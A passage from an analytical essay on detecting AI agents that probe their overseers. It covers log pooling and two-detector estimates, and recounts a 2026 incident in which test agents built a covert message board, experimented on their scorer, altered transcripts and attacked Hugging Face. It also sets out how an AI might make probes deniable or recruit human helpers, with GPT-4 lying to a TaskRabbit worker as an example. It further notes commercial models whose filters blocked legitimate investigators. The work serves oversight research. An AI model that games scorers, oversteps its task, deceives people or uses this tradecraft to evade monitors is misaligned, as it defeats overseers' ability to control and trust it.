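A developer faces the same problem on a larger scale, because thousands of copies of one model may be working for different customers. Suppose four copies each make one request that a server refuses. If each customer keeps its own log, nobody sees more than one refusal. Pooling the logs and treating the four requests as the work of one agent gives a likelihood ratio of 256 under Jung and colleagues' assumptions.

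It is hard to know which requests to pool. Suppose 100 copies make one request each, and four of the copies are probing. The overseer should expect about 22 refusals, compared with 20 if all 100 were innocent. Chance alone often moves the total by four either way, so the overseer can't distinguish the two extra refusals from chance. It can find the four probes only if they have something else in common, such as a request for the same payroll file. An overseer that sorts the pooled records by target, method or time has a much better chance of finding them than one that only counts refusals.

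Monitoring only a sample of the traffic makes this harder. According to rud.is, one of Anthropic's monitors reads 25% of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. Another monitor reads all the reasoning output of common agent software, but not the prompts. If two related requests fall in the traffic sampled at 0.2%, and the monitor picks requests independently, the chance that it reads both is 1 in 250,000. An overseer that keeps all the records can look up the second request once the first raises suspicion.

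Spreading probes over many copies also has disadvantages for the AI. Copies don't automatically share what they learn, so they have to pass the results to whichever copy will use them, perhaps through a shared file or a message, and that transfer leaves its own trace. Copies of one model also have the same learned parameters, so a confirmed probe by one is a reason to examine them all.

### Estimating what nobody found

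An overseer can sometimes estimate how many probes it has missed by comparing two independent detectors. Ecologists estimate the number of animals in an area in much the same way. Suppose that one detector finds 40 probes and another finds 30, and that 12 appear on both lists. The second detector found 12 of the first one's 40, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all probes, and it found 30, there must be about 100:

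40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100.

Together, the detectors found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different probes, so an estimated 42 remain unseen. Because the overlap is small, chance alone could make the estimate wrong by about 30 in either direction.

The calculation also assumes that a probe missed by one detector is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. But detectors often miss the same kinds of probe. If there were another 100 probes of a kind that neither could recognise, the two lists would not change and the estimate would still be 100, although the true number would be 200. More generally, if the probes that are easier for one detector to catch are also easier for the other, the lists overlap more than the calculation assumes and the estimate is too low.

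Anthropic's study of testers provides a rare check on the formula, because the number of dangerous commands was known. The monitor blocked 937 of the 1,053, and the testers refused 143. According to Anthropic, the testers refused only 6 that the monitor had allowed, so both caught 137. The formula gives 937 × 143 ÷ 137, or about 978 commands in all. Since the monitor and the testers together caught 943, about 35 should have escaped both, but 110 did. The testers had refused 14.6% of the commands that the monitor blocked and only 5.2% of those it allowed, so the commands that the monitor missed were also harder for people to catch.

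Overseers can reduce this error by choosing detectors that use different evidence. The Claude Code monitor doesn't read the agent's explanations or its chain of thought, partly so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. Anthropic points out that this monitor could catch a model that hid its reasoning but took a forbidden action, while a chain-of-thought monitor could catch one whose actions looked innocent. But if each detector tends to catch the probes that the other misses, their lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

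Two searches that share a definition can miss the same cases, as Anthropic's searches for break-ins by its own models show. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had left out. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that this search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. These results don't establish that nothing was missed, even though the two-detector formula gives a total of 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4. Anthropic knew about all four incidents before the larger search, and both searches looked for models that had reached the internet. Neither would have picked out an agent that asked for a payroll file on its own company's network to see whether anyone objected.

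## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: experiments on a scorer and the record they left

The best-documented case of AI agents experimenting on a system that judged them occurred in July 2026, during a routine OpenAI test of how well its models could attack software. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, although the company had meant to keep them apart. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test would score them. Their experiments left far more evidence than a single request for a payroll file would, and OpenAI's staff had seen similar activity weeks before the break-in.

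### The test and the message board

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Agents are told that they will fail if they get the flag any other way. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

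Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't lead to the flag. An agent stuck on one of these explored its surroundings and noticed that many other agents were using the same internal store of software packages, Artifactory. On the evening of 8 July, it left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Within an hour of that first request, one agent had suggested a way to calculate the flag for any task without attacking anything, and another later confirmed that it worked. METR understands that OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so the agents could have submitted calculated flags and received full marks. They generally held back because they took the paper describing ExploitGym to mean that the scorer would also check each agent's transcript, the full record of what it did, and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't included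 any such check. Most of the agents' activity on the board from the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face began was on projects to get past it.

### Experiments on the scorer

An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not try a calculated flag and then tell the others whether it had passed. On 9 July, one agent proposed that an agent near the end of its run leave behind a small program that would report to the board when the scorer started work. The agent leaving the program would learn nothing from the report, and a fault in the program could make that agent fail its own task. In the first attempts, agents often set off their programs by accident and apologised to the board for the false alarm. A few later reports were real, but they showed only that something had read the flag. On 11 July, after a day of failures, one report included the beginning of the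 command that ran the scorer.

The agent that had proposed the method planned a more ambitious version for its own submission, but deleted the program minutes before submitting. It had reasoned that the possible benefit was below 5% and the risk of spoiling its task was perhaps more than 20%. The agent deciding whether to test a watched channel weighs benefit against risk in much the same way.

Many of the others had almost nothing to lose. Agents that had seen the calculated flag assumed that the scorer would find it in their transcripts and fail them whatever they did next. One such agent still had a very large computing budget, but reasoned that its "own utility maybe already near zero" and agreed to end its run early for an experiment. Coordinating agents looked for volunteers with little budget left and pressured those who hesitated. In one type of trial, a volunteer tried to disable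 the program it was supposed to attack, to see whether the system would load an easier version that the agents had prepared. If this failed, the volunteer couldn't restore the original and would almost certainly fail its task. METR never saw the substitution succeed, but it found several cases in which volunteers crashed or ended their own runs while giving the others useful information.

The agents were quite good at rejecting false ideas when they had evidence. Their computers sometimes restarted without warning, and one agent suggested that a shortage of memory was the cause. Others reported restarts with plenty of memory free, and the idea lost support. Another agent predicted when the next wave of restarts would come, and others soon pointed out that it was wrong. Any agent could report a restart, but none could report the result of its submission, so the agents had no similar way to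 correct the belief in a transcript check on the board. The agent that deleted its program may have submitted a calculated flag and passed, but it couldn't have told anyone.

Silent monitoring is supposed to make probes less useful by returning nothing to the agent, and OpenAI's scorer accidentally did much the same. It kept the agents ignorant but didn't stop them from probing. They spent days looking for other ways to learn about the scorer, leaving tens of thousands of messages for investigators to find. If they had known that nothing checked their transcripts, they could have submitted the calculated flags and left a much smaller record.

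### From the scorer to Hugging Face

On 9 July, the agent that had started the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that contained another model's attempts at a similar test, and asked whether any other agent had a login. Agents found working credentials on the public internet the next day, and on 11 July they used flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own commands there. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours quickly joined in. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

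METR used AI analysts to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysts tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. They judged that the main motive was to understand the scorer for about 60% of the agents and to get solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Some agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and joined hoping to find something interesting.

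Agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, but such concerns rarely changed what the others did, and none alerted a human. One agent reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July, and METR couldn't establish why. Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July. By then the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer.

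### Warnings from May to July

Other agents had used the package store as a message board during training in May, before the agents of 8 July did. The table lists the main warnings, mostly from OpenAI's timeline, and shows which of the four stages of detection (recording, flagging, interpretation and attribution) failed each time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents left notes for one another in the package store and used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this around 26 May. | Interpretation: in early July, the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't know what the notes meant |
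| 27 June | An alert warned of agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board, but advised that the run could continue. | Interpretation: staff knew the source but didn't treat the activity as dangerous |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic knocked out the store. Staff found an unauthorised user and other signs that somebody had taken administrator control. | Interpretation: staff fixed the software but missed the importance of the messages |
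| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its security tests with a rebuilt store. | Interpretation: the repairs didn't change how the agents behaved |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new board, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. | Flagging: OpenAI detected nothing suspicious until 19 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. | Attribution: it didn't know which model was responsible |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to another ExploitGym run. | Attribution: staff saw no link to Hugging Face yet |
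| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. | Nothing: the match completed the attribution |

Recording worked fairly well throughout, but before the attack there was trouble, mostly with interpreting the records. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice of 27 June, but the fact that this was a hacking test may have played a part. An agent with orders to attack software might scan a network as part of its job, so an alert about a scan is much weaker evidence of misconduct in that setting than it would be for an agent that writes sales reports.

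After the outage, OpenAI removed the agents' shared login, blocked the weak points they had used and reported the main flaw to Artifactory's maker. The rebuild also erased the old messages from the store. But OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were using the earlier message board, and the model still had the habit of using one after the rebuild. Agents reached a public website just after midnight on 8 July and had a new board that afternoon.

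Hugging Face's case was easier to interpret. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports a talk in which Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf described a large number of simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy. The company's security team quickly recognized from their number and odd pattern that this was not an ordinary human attack. Spreading the work over hundreds of agents didn't hide the attack, because they all targeted the same company over one weekend.

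OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The alert of 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's own systems. The next day, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found. Its records also contained the network name of OpenAI's package store and an outside storage account that the agents had used, and these three matches together made coincidence implausible.

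OpenAI claims that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since introduced would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made that claim, so the claim is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch a kind of misconduct nobody has seen before.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had disclosed only 27 cases publicly. The larger figure counts losses of control, not successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which relays a report by NBC News, adds the accusation that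 OpenAI ignored warning signs. The complaint also covers a later escape, on 20 September, which OpenAI allegedly detected within minutes. Nothing stopped the training run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before people stepped in. If that is right, detection had improved greatly since July, but the response was still slow.

### How investigators read the record

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and finished in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face reported that this analysis separated real damage from "decoy activity". The agents' reasoning contains little about misleading people, so some of the decoys may have been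 failed experiments.

The outside investigators were two members of METR's staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August and examined about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They couldn't read that much themselves, so they gave most of it to AI agents. OpenAI provided the model use, worth about $400,000, for free.

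These AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They produced more than 1,000 pages. In one case they overlooked a large amount of data, and in another they invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One analyst described a code change that an agent had submitted to Hugging Face, but didn't make clear that the change was malicious. METR noticed no lies in the analysis, but isn't confident that it would have caught them. These problems matter most for the findings about motives, since the count of messages depends much less on an analyst's judgement.

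The investigators tested how complete their transcripts were by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the author of each. They found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 cases and a likely author in 6 more, leaving one unexplained. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it, because some had gaps or ended early. The selection OpenAI had supplied in the first two visits contained about 30%.

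This check has the same weakness as two detectors that miss the same cases. OpenAI had found most of the transcripts by searching for mentions of the board, so an agent that never used the board could be missing from both the messages and the transcripts. Agents also shared files through outside services, though METR thinks only a small minority of their communication took place there.

METR found that agents had altered parts of their own transcripts in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All of the alterations looked like small, obvious tests, but METR can't rule out subtler ones that it missed. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both accounts could be true if those systems use a different record from the one the investigators received, but neither report settles whether they do. The reports came out on the same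 day, and METR hadn't seen OpenAI's before publication.

OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July and left out earlier training and the later activity in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from cases METR points out. METR stands by its findings but admits that some of its decisions about wording and redactions reflected a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators.

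### Cheating for a score or working towards a longer plan

After the incident, OpenAI searched the reasoning text from a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that what it calls out-of-bounds infrastructure probing had become more common as training went on. This category is broader than strategic probing, because an agent can search for a missing tool without considering how anyone will respond. In one example, an agent had to publish a post on a test website with a particular update time, but the website offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that it could take full control of the machine, and changed the time that way. It received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in later tasks. OpenAI also looked for unauthorised communication between agents in one of the training runs behind the research model, and found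 that it remained about as frequent but became more serious.

The tasks on the message board fit this explanation. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they had more time to work.

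ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve with the intended flaw, but only 22% remain unsolved. If both numbers are right, models have given correct answers to at least about 70 tasks that can't be solved that way.

The scoring rules also gave the agents little reason to be honest. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays a Fortune article of 16 October, describes an analysis by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors. An agent that admitted it couldn't solve a task received the same failing mark as one caught cheating. Knox thinks this was probably one of the reasons for the agents' behaviour. In the earlier example of the watched channel, a probe was worth 50 − 150*d* because being caught carried a penalty of 100. Without that penalty, it is worth 50 × (1 − *d*), which is positive unless the overseers are certain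 to catch it.

Probing and cheating rose during training in OpenAI's data, but that doesn't prove that the rewards caused the rise. An Anthropic experiment, also described by Financiarul, supports that explanation. Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes, and the model became more willing to break rules in new simulations. In one, it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers.

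The agents' sacrifices are harder to explain as reward hacking. The AI Carlsmith describes, which cares only about its current score, would have no use for information that arrives after the task ends. Yet some of these agents gave up their own tasks to collect such information for others. Of the 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, the AI analysts also tagged 66 as interested in credentials or shared infrastructure more broadly. An AI gathering resources for a long-term plan would be interested in them too.

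But many of the volunteers thought they had already failed, so they had little to lose. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate through an official messaging tool, and it believes this habit carried over to improvised boards. The agents' reasoning repeatedly mentions helping "peers" and the "collective". According to METR, though, the group was working towards a way to get passing scores on impossible tasks. Neither investigation reports a plan to gain power after the test, although METR didn't examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

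Reward hacking is therefore the better explanation, though the group of agents doing it could plan over several days. Their experiments on the scorer fully qualify as probes, whether or not the agents had a goal beyond the test, because they ran them to learn how the scorer worked and use the answer later.

The evidence about the AIs' motives comes mostly from their messages and chains of thought. They made little effort to hide these from people, although a few gave malicious uploads harmless-looking labels. The network logs alone would have shown scans, stolen credentials and repeated failures, and an AI preparing to escape its developer's control could have left the same traces.

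## Deniable actions

The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly wrote down what they were doing and why. An AI that expected people to read its logs could choose probes that have an innocent explanation. For example, an agent that asks for the payroll file might have confused two folders. An act is deniable if observers can't rule out an innocent explanation to the standard they need, which depends on who they are and what they want to do about the act.

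In *Non-Epistemic Deniability*, Berstler adapts a definition by the philosophers Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou that makes this explicit. A speaker has deniability relative to a particular audience and a particular response if, once she has denied the act, the audience's evidence doesn't entitle it to treat the act as a reason for that response. The payroll request could be deniable before a court but not to an engineer deciding whether to read the rest of the log.

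A simple calculation shows how far the standard can vary. Suppose the overseer loses *K* by responding to an innocent agent and *L* by leaving a probing agent alone. If the probability of a probe is *P*, the expected loss is (1 − *P*) × *K* from responding and *P* × *L* from doing nothing. Responding is therefore better when *P* is above *K* ÷ (*K* + *L*). The values below are invented, with *L* set at 100 throughout.

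| Response | Cost if the agent is innocent | Probability of a probe needed |
|---|---|---|
| Read the rest of the log | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Suspend the session | 1 | 1% |
| Block the agent from shared systems for a week | 25 | 20% |
| Withdraw the model from all customers | 900 | 90% |

If the overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that the payroll request was a probe, the agent has deniability against the last two responses but not the first two.

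A high probability of guilt may not be enough to justify blame. Peet (2024), in *The Puzzle of Plausible Deniability*, describes a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 10 of whom bought tickets. Any given spectator is 99% likely to have got in without paying, but most people think it would be wrong to convict him on that basis. It would still be sensible to check his ticket at the next rodeo. Peet thinks a hinted bribe works the same way. He cites Lee and Pinker's *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, which found that most people put the chance that a driver's hint was a bribe at 99%. A police officer who hears the hint still can't rule out that this driver is one of the few naive enough to think he can pay a fine at the roadside. On Peet's account, the officer doesn't know it was a bribe, so she can't properly hold the driver responsible, but she can take precautions.

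### Secrets, ambiguity and open secrets

A deniable act need not be secret. *Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) quotes a distinction that British officials drew in 1964, when Britain was fighting undeclared wars in Yemen and Indonesia. In an "untraceable" operation, nobody could prove the government's involvement and ideally nobody would suspect it. In a "deniable" one, the government was probably involved and some evidence showed it, but ministers thought they could get away with a denial in Parliament or at the United Nations. The payroll request can be deniable but not untraceable, because the permission server records which account made it.

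Ambiguity isn't enough for deniability either. Camp argues in *Just saying, just kidding* that a speaker keeps plausible deniability when her words have at least one other reading that the listener can't rule out and that would make the remark reasonable at that point in the conversation. If every reasonable reading commits her to the same objectionable message, she can't deny the message by claiming she meant a different reading. Acts work similarly. An agent that switches off an audit log may have been testing the auditors or clumsily saving disk space, but either way the log is off and the overseer has a good reason to revoke that permission.

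Camp argues against the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, who thinks that nobody can hold a speaker responsible for an insinuation because it depends on the speaker's private intentions. Camp's test is how a reasonable speaker would expect a reasonable listener to understand the words. This test would suit an overseer, who could apply it without settling what went on inside the model. It works less well for acts than for speech, because people share many conventions about hints but have no comparable convention about what an unusual file request means.

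Cormac and Aldrich focus mainly on a different situation, which they call implausible deniability, where the target knows which state is responsible but that state still doesn't admit it. The Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser knew so much about the British operation against his interests in Yemen that he sent its leaders a Christmas card. During the Cold War, both sides often kept up the fiction of secrecy because an open accusation would have put them under pressure to escalate. Cormac and Aldrich call this tacit collusion.

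Philosophers disagree about whether such cases involve deniability at all. Dinges and Zakkou call them cases of "untouchability", meaning that the audience would be foolish to respond even though it may know the truth. In Berstler's example, a professor insults a colleague who can't safely object because she controls a grant he needs. Berstler argues that social norms can also create real deniability. If everyone in an office knows about an affair but nobody may mention it, the couple can't protest at a sly joke about it without admitting that everybody knows. Peet suspects that the dispute is only about words, but an overseer would need a different remedy in each case, because better evidence can defeat an innocent explanation but doesn't help when a group already knows and prefers not to act.

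### The veiled bribe

An AI looking for allies has to find out who would cooperate without alarming those who wouldn't. Pinker, Nowak and Lee analyse a human version of this problem in *The logic of indirect speech*. A police officer stops a driver for running a red light. The driver wants to offer a bribe, but doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt and will take it or honest and will arrest him. He can say nothing, offer a bribe openly, or hint at one by asking whether they could take care of the matter there.

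In the paper, the driver considers offering $50. Suppose the fine is $100, an arrest costs him the equivalent of $1,000, and half of all officers are corrupt.

| What the driver does | Cost with a corrupt officer | Cost with an honest officer | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Offers the bribe openly | 50 | 1,000 | 525 |
| Hints at a bribe | 50 | 100 | 75 |

The open offer beats silence only if fewer than about 5.3% of officers (50 ÷ 950) are honest. The hint is better than silence because a corrupt officer accepts it and an honest one just writes the ticket.

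Pinker and colleagues first assume that corrupt and honest officers are equally likely to act on a driver's remark, and that this probability rises in a straight line as the remark becomes more direct. Under those assumptions, hinting at a bribe is never the best choice. It becomes the best choice when the two kinds of officer have different thresholds, so that a corrupt officer will accept a remark that is too vague for an honest officer to make an arrest. They think this is realistic because honest drivers sometimes make similar remarks, and an officer who arrests one of them may face a charge of false arrest.

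Now suppose that an honest officer can punish the driver on suspicion, and does so with probability *p*. With an honest officer, the hint then costs 1,000*p* + 100 × (1 − *p*), or 100 + 900*p*. Averaged over both kinds of officer, it costs

0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (100 + 900*p*) = 75 + 450*p*,

which is less than the 100 that silence costs only when *p* is below about 5.6%. The limit also depends on how many officers are honest. If nine in ten are, *p* has to be below about 0.6%. If only one in ten is, the hint is worthwhile up to 50%. An AI surrounded by mostly loyal people would therefore have very little room for hints.

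A corrupt officer may also miss the hint. If he takes it up with probability *r*, and half of all officers are corrupt, the average cost becomes 100 − 25*r* + 450*p*. The hint then lowers the average cost only if *r* is more than 18 times *p*. The driver can reduce the risk of punishment by making his remark vaguer, but a corrupt officer is then less likely to understand it.

He could instead approach the subject gradually. Pinker and colleagues imagine a driver who starts by remarking on the lovely morning, then apologises for speeding, praises the police, asks about donating to a police charity and finally suggests settling things without paperwork. He can judge the officer's reply at each step and stop if it is cold. But an honest officer can also combine the remarks as evidence. If each of the five were twice as probable from a briber as from an innocent driver, and they were independent,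 their combined likelihood ratio would be 32. The real figure would be lower, since a talkative innocent driver might make several of them.

Hints can protect a speaker even when both sides understand them. According to Pinker and colleagues, an open offer creates common knowledge, in which each side knows what was offered, knows that the other knows, and so on without end. After a hint, each side may be privately sure what it meant and still act as if nothing had happened. Hints are also hard for outsiders to interpret, because their meaning depends on what came before and on the speaker's tone. Camp adds that a witness can't easily reproduce a pause or a wink later. She opens with advice, attributed to the Boston political boss Martin Lomasney, to speak rather than write, nod rather than speak, and wink rather than nod.

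An agent that communicates by text can only write, which Lomasney considered the riskiest of these options. A contractor who receives its hypothetical question about the paperwork can usually show someone else the exact words and the conversation leading up to them.

### Limited probes and reconnaissance flights

States have used small, deniable moves to test one another's defences. The political scientists Alexander George and Richard Smoke described one such move, the limited probe, in *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974). A state that believes nobody will defend a piece of territory may seize it. If it isn't sure, it may make a small move that forces the other side to show how committed it is, then decide from the response whether to stop or go further. This is consistent with the example of the watched channel, where a probe is most useful when the chances are about even. If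 the move is easy to reverse, the state also has an excuse, since it can say that a patrol that turned back had lost its way.

During the Cold War, American aircraft flew along the borders of the Soviet Union, and sometimes across them, partly to test its air defences. A radar gives out no signal to record while it is switched off, but an approaching aircraft could provoke the operators into turning it on. Analysts could then work out where the radar was, which frequencies it used and where the coverage had gaps. The defenders could learn more about an intruder by tracking it, but they would also give away more about themselves. An AI's overseers have an easier choice, because a monitor can read a log without sending out anything the agent could detect.

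Crews sometimes died on these flights. In April 1950, Soviet fighters shot down a US Navy Privateer over the Baltic, killing all ten men aboard. The Soviet government claimed that the plane had entered its airspace over Latvia, while the US government insisted that it had been over the open sea. In September 1958, Soviet fighters shot down an American C-130 that had crossed from Turkey into Soviet Armenia, killing all 17 people aboard. Disputing an aircraft's exact position could help a government deny an incursion to diplomats, but it couldn't protect the crew from a pilot who had orders to shoot.

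The U-2 spy plane shows how an open secret can end. When the United States began flying U-2s over the Soviet Union in July 1956, it learned that Soviet radar could track them, contrary to the CIA's hopes. For almost four years, Soviet leaders knew about the flights and complained mostly in private, partly because a public protest would have revealed that they couldn't shoot the planes down. In May 1960 they shot one down, and the American cover story collapsed within days. A summit in Paris failed, and the United States stopped flying over the Soviet Union, losing its best way of looking inside the country. An AI whose probe was discovered could similarly lose the access it needed for the next one.

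### An AI's excuses

Language models misread instructions, invent file names and retry commands that have already failed, so an AI could pass off probing as one of these errors. Anthropic tested its Claude Code monitor on 52 real cases in which agents had gone beyond what their users wanted during ordinary work. An overseer who sees another such case will reasonably assume that it is another mistake. If innocent agents open a forbidden file in 1% of sessions and probing agents in 2%, seeing an agent open the file only doubles the odds that it is probing.

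These excuses get weaker as models improve. If innocent agents opened a forbidden file in only 0.01% of sessions and probing agents did so in 2%, opening the file would have a likelihood ratio of 200 in favor of probing. An agent that has rewritten a large program without error will also find it hard to pass off an elementary mistake as innocent, especially if the mistake shows which alarms work.

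The developer also knows more about its model than the officer knows about the driver. In Peet's analysis, the driver's excuse works because he is a stranger to the officer and could be very naive. A developer can check how the same model behaved in millions of other sessions, and may be able to rerun the model from the same starting point to help tell error from intent.

The developer can also act without the proof a court would require. It can close an agent's session or cancel its login on a suspicion of 1%, and the agent has no right of appeal. In the veiled-bribe model, this raises *p*, the chance that an honest person or system will punish a hint. It also narrows the gap between the two thresholds, because an overseer who makes a mistake risks much less than an officer who arrests an innocent driver. A contractor who forwards an odd message to the security team risks looking foolish,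 at worst. He may do so more than 5.6% of the time, but only if he finds the message odd.

### Suspicion that attaches to every copy

Copies of one AI model share their learned parameters, so acts that are individually deniable can together make a strong case against the model as a whole. By contrast, an employer who sees one contractor behave suspiciously learns little about the others.

Suppose a developer initially puts the chance that a model has a hidden plan at 1%. A model with such a plan would commit a particular small breach in 40% of the sessions that offered an opportunity, and an innocent model would do so in 20%. One breach has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it raises the developer's estimate only to about 2%. Now suppose 50 copies each get one opportunity and 20 of them commit the breach. Each breach multiplies the odds by 2, and each of the 30 sessions without one multiplies them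 by 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. The combined likelihood ratio is about 187, which raises the estimate from 1% to 65%. If 40 out of 100 copies committed the breach, the estimate would rise to 99.7%.

By then, an innocent mistake would explain any one breach but not all 40. To conclude this, the developer has to know how often an innocent model would make that mistake. If its rate is also 40%, the 40 breaches aren't evidence of probing. Copies can also share an innocent cause, such as a badly written instruction. The breaches then aren't independent, and all 40 together may be little stronger evidence than one.

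Shared suspicion also makes getting caught worse for the AI, because the developer may restrict every copy at once. In the veiled-bribe model, this is like raising the cost of an arrest. If an arrest cost $10,000, the hint would be better than silence only when *p* was below about 0.5%. An AI with a long-term plan that depended on the other copies would have to take the restrictions on them into account, while one that cared only about its own session would ignore them.

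### When acting on suspicion is expensive

A developer may have the authority to withdraw a model on weak suspicion but be unwilling to use it. Withdrawing a popular model would cost revenue, break customers' products and help competitors. This is why withdrawing the model requires a probability of 90% in the first table, while suspending one session requires only 1%. The problem is worse because suspicion of one copy extends to the others, so a developer that stops trusting a model may have to replace every copy, whereas an employer can dismiss one worker and keep the rest. For commercial reasons, a developer could therefore demand as much proof as a court would before withdrawing a model.

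The events before the Hugging Face intrusion are some evidence for this, since OpenAI continued its security tests despite the warnings in June and early July. They don't prove that money was the reason, because the tests were internal and staff may have believed they had fixed the problem.

However, OpenAI paused internal use of its long-running model without having shown that the model had a hidden plan. Pausing a model internally disrupts far fewer people than taking a product away from paying customers, so the case is weak evidence of what a developer would do with its main product.

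The history of covert action suggests how such reluctance could become a habit. Cormac and Aldrich describe governments that had reason not to mention an operation they knew about, because acknowledging it would have forced them to respond. A developer might be in a similar position if formally finding that a model had probed obliged it to notify a regulator or delay a release. Its staff could all suspect the model and still keep recording each incident as a bug. Implausible deniability would then protect the AI, and adding another monitor wouldn't help, because the developer would still have to decide to acknowledge the probing.

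A developer can avoid some of this by deciding on limited responses in advance. For example, it could require human approval for payments after one suspicious purchase, or remove an agent's access to a server after one unexplained login. The developer can justify these responses with little evidence and without declaring the whole model untrustworthy. But an AI could move on to a permission it still has. If the incidents continue, the restrictions will also make the model less useful to customers, so the developer would lose less by withdrawing it and would need less proof to justify doing so.

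## Human intermediaries and possible allies

An AI could also get a person to carry out part of a probe. The agent that wanted to know whether anyone would question a new cloud account could pay a contractor to open one in his own name. The hosting company would then have the contractor's details and no sign of an AI. But the contractor would know who asked him, and his bank would have a record of the agent's payment. He might also refuse, tell a colleague, or do the job in a way the agent didn't intend.

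How much danger a human helper poses to the AI depends on what he knows. A witting helper knows that he is helping an AI do something its overseers would forbid. He could expose the plan, but he would usually incriminate himself by doing so. An unwitting helper thinks he is doing ordinary work. He can't reveal a plan he doesn't know about, but he has no reason to keep quiet, and he would probably show an investigator his invoice and the whole conversation. A person the AI is only sounding out hasn't agreed to anything, so he risks little by reporting the approach, and the AI has to approach him before it knows how he will react.

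OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes a test in which GPT-4 deceived a human helper. Researchers had the model ask a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot. The model reasoned that it shouldn't admit this, told him that it had a vision impairment, and got the solution. The test showed that a helper may ask whether he is dealing with an AI and still accept a false answer. Because researchers operated the website for the model, the test didn't establish that it could have hired him alone.

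### The risk from repeated approaches

Suppose each person the AI approaches reports it with probability *r*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people reports it is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. If *r* is 0.1 and the AI approaches ten people, the chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

But the AI can stop as soon as it has enough help. Suppose each person agrees to help with probability *a*, reports the approach with probability *r*, and otherwise refuses and says nothing. Silent refusals only delay the outcome, so the chance that the AI finds a helper before anyone reports it is *a* ÷ (*a* + *r*). The chance that it finds three helpers before anyone reports it is that fraction cubed.

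| Chance that a person agrees | Chance that a person reports it | Chance of one helper before any report | Chance of three helpers before any report |
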